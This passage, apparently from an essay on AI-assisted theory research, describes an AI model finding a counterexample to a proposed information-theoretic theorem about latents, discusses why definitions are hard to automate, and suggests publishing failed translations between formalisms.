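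AI can also help correct a proposed theorem. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the function's mediation error would be no larger than the original latent's and its redundancy error at most a constant multiple of the latent's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy that is wrong one time in ten. The latent reveals X one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing, so its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A function that reveals nothing has too large a mediation error, and any other function has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times the latent's. If the latent reveals X one time in a thousand, the ratio is a thousand, so no constant is enough. Claude also suggested a weaker statement that avoids the problem.

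But the contributor had already decided what kind of theorem would be useful. *VALG* (2026) observes that formal proof systems generally take the target statement as fixed and do not judge whether a revised statement still answers the original research question. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect slower progress on definitions: people have to evaluate conceptual work mostly by thinking about it, which is a weak test.

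Other researchers are using AI for theory in similar ways. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which studies people who fail to coordinate with their own future selves, developed its mathematics with substantial help from AI. In the neighbouring field of interpretability, GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), and researchers then had them checked in Lean.

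Now that proofs take less work, researchers could also build the record of failed unifications that the historical cases lack. They could have AI systems attempt translations between many pairs of formalisms and publish the failures as well as the successes. A counterexample could prove that a translation is impossible, but a failed search alone would not.
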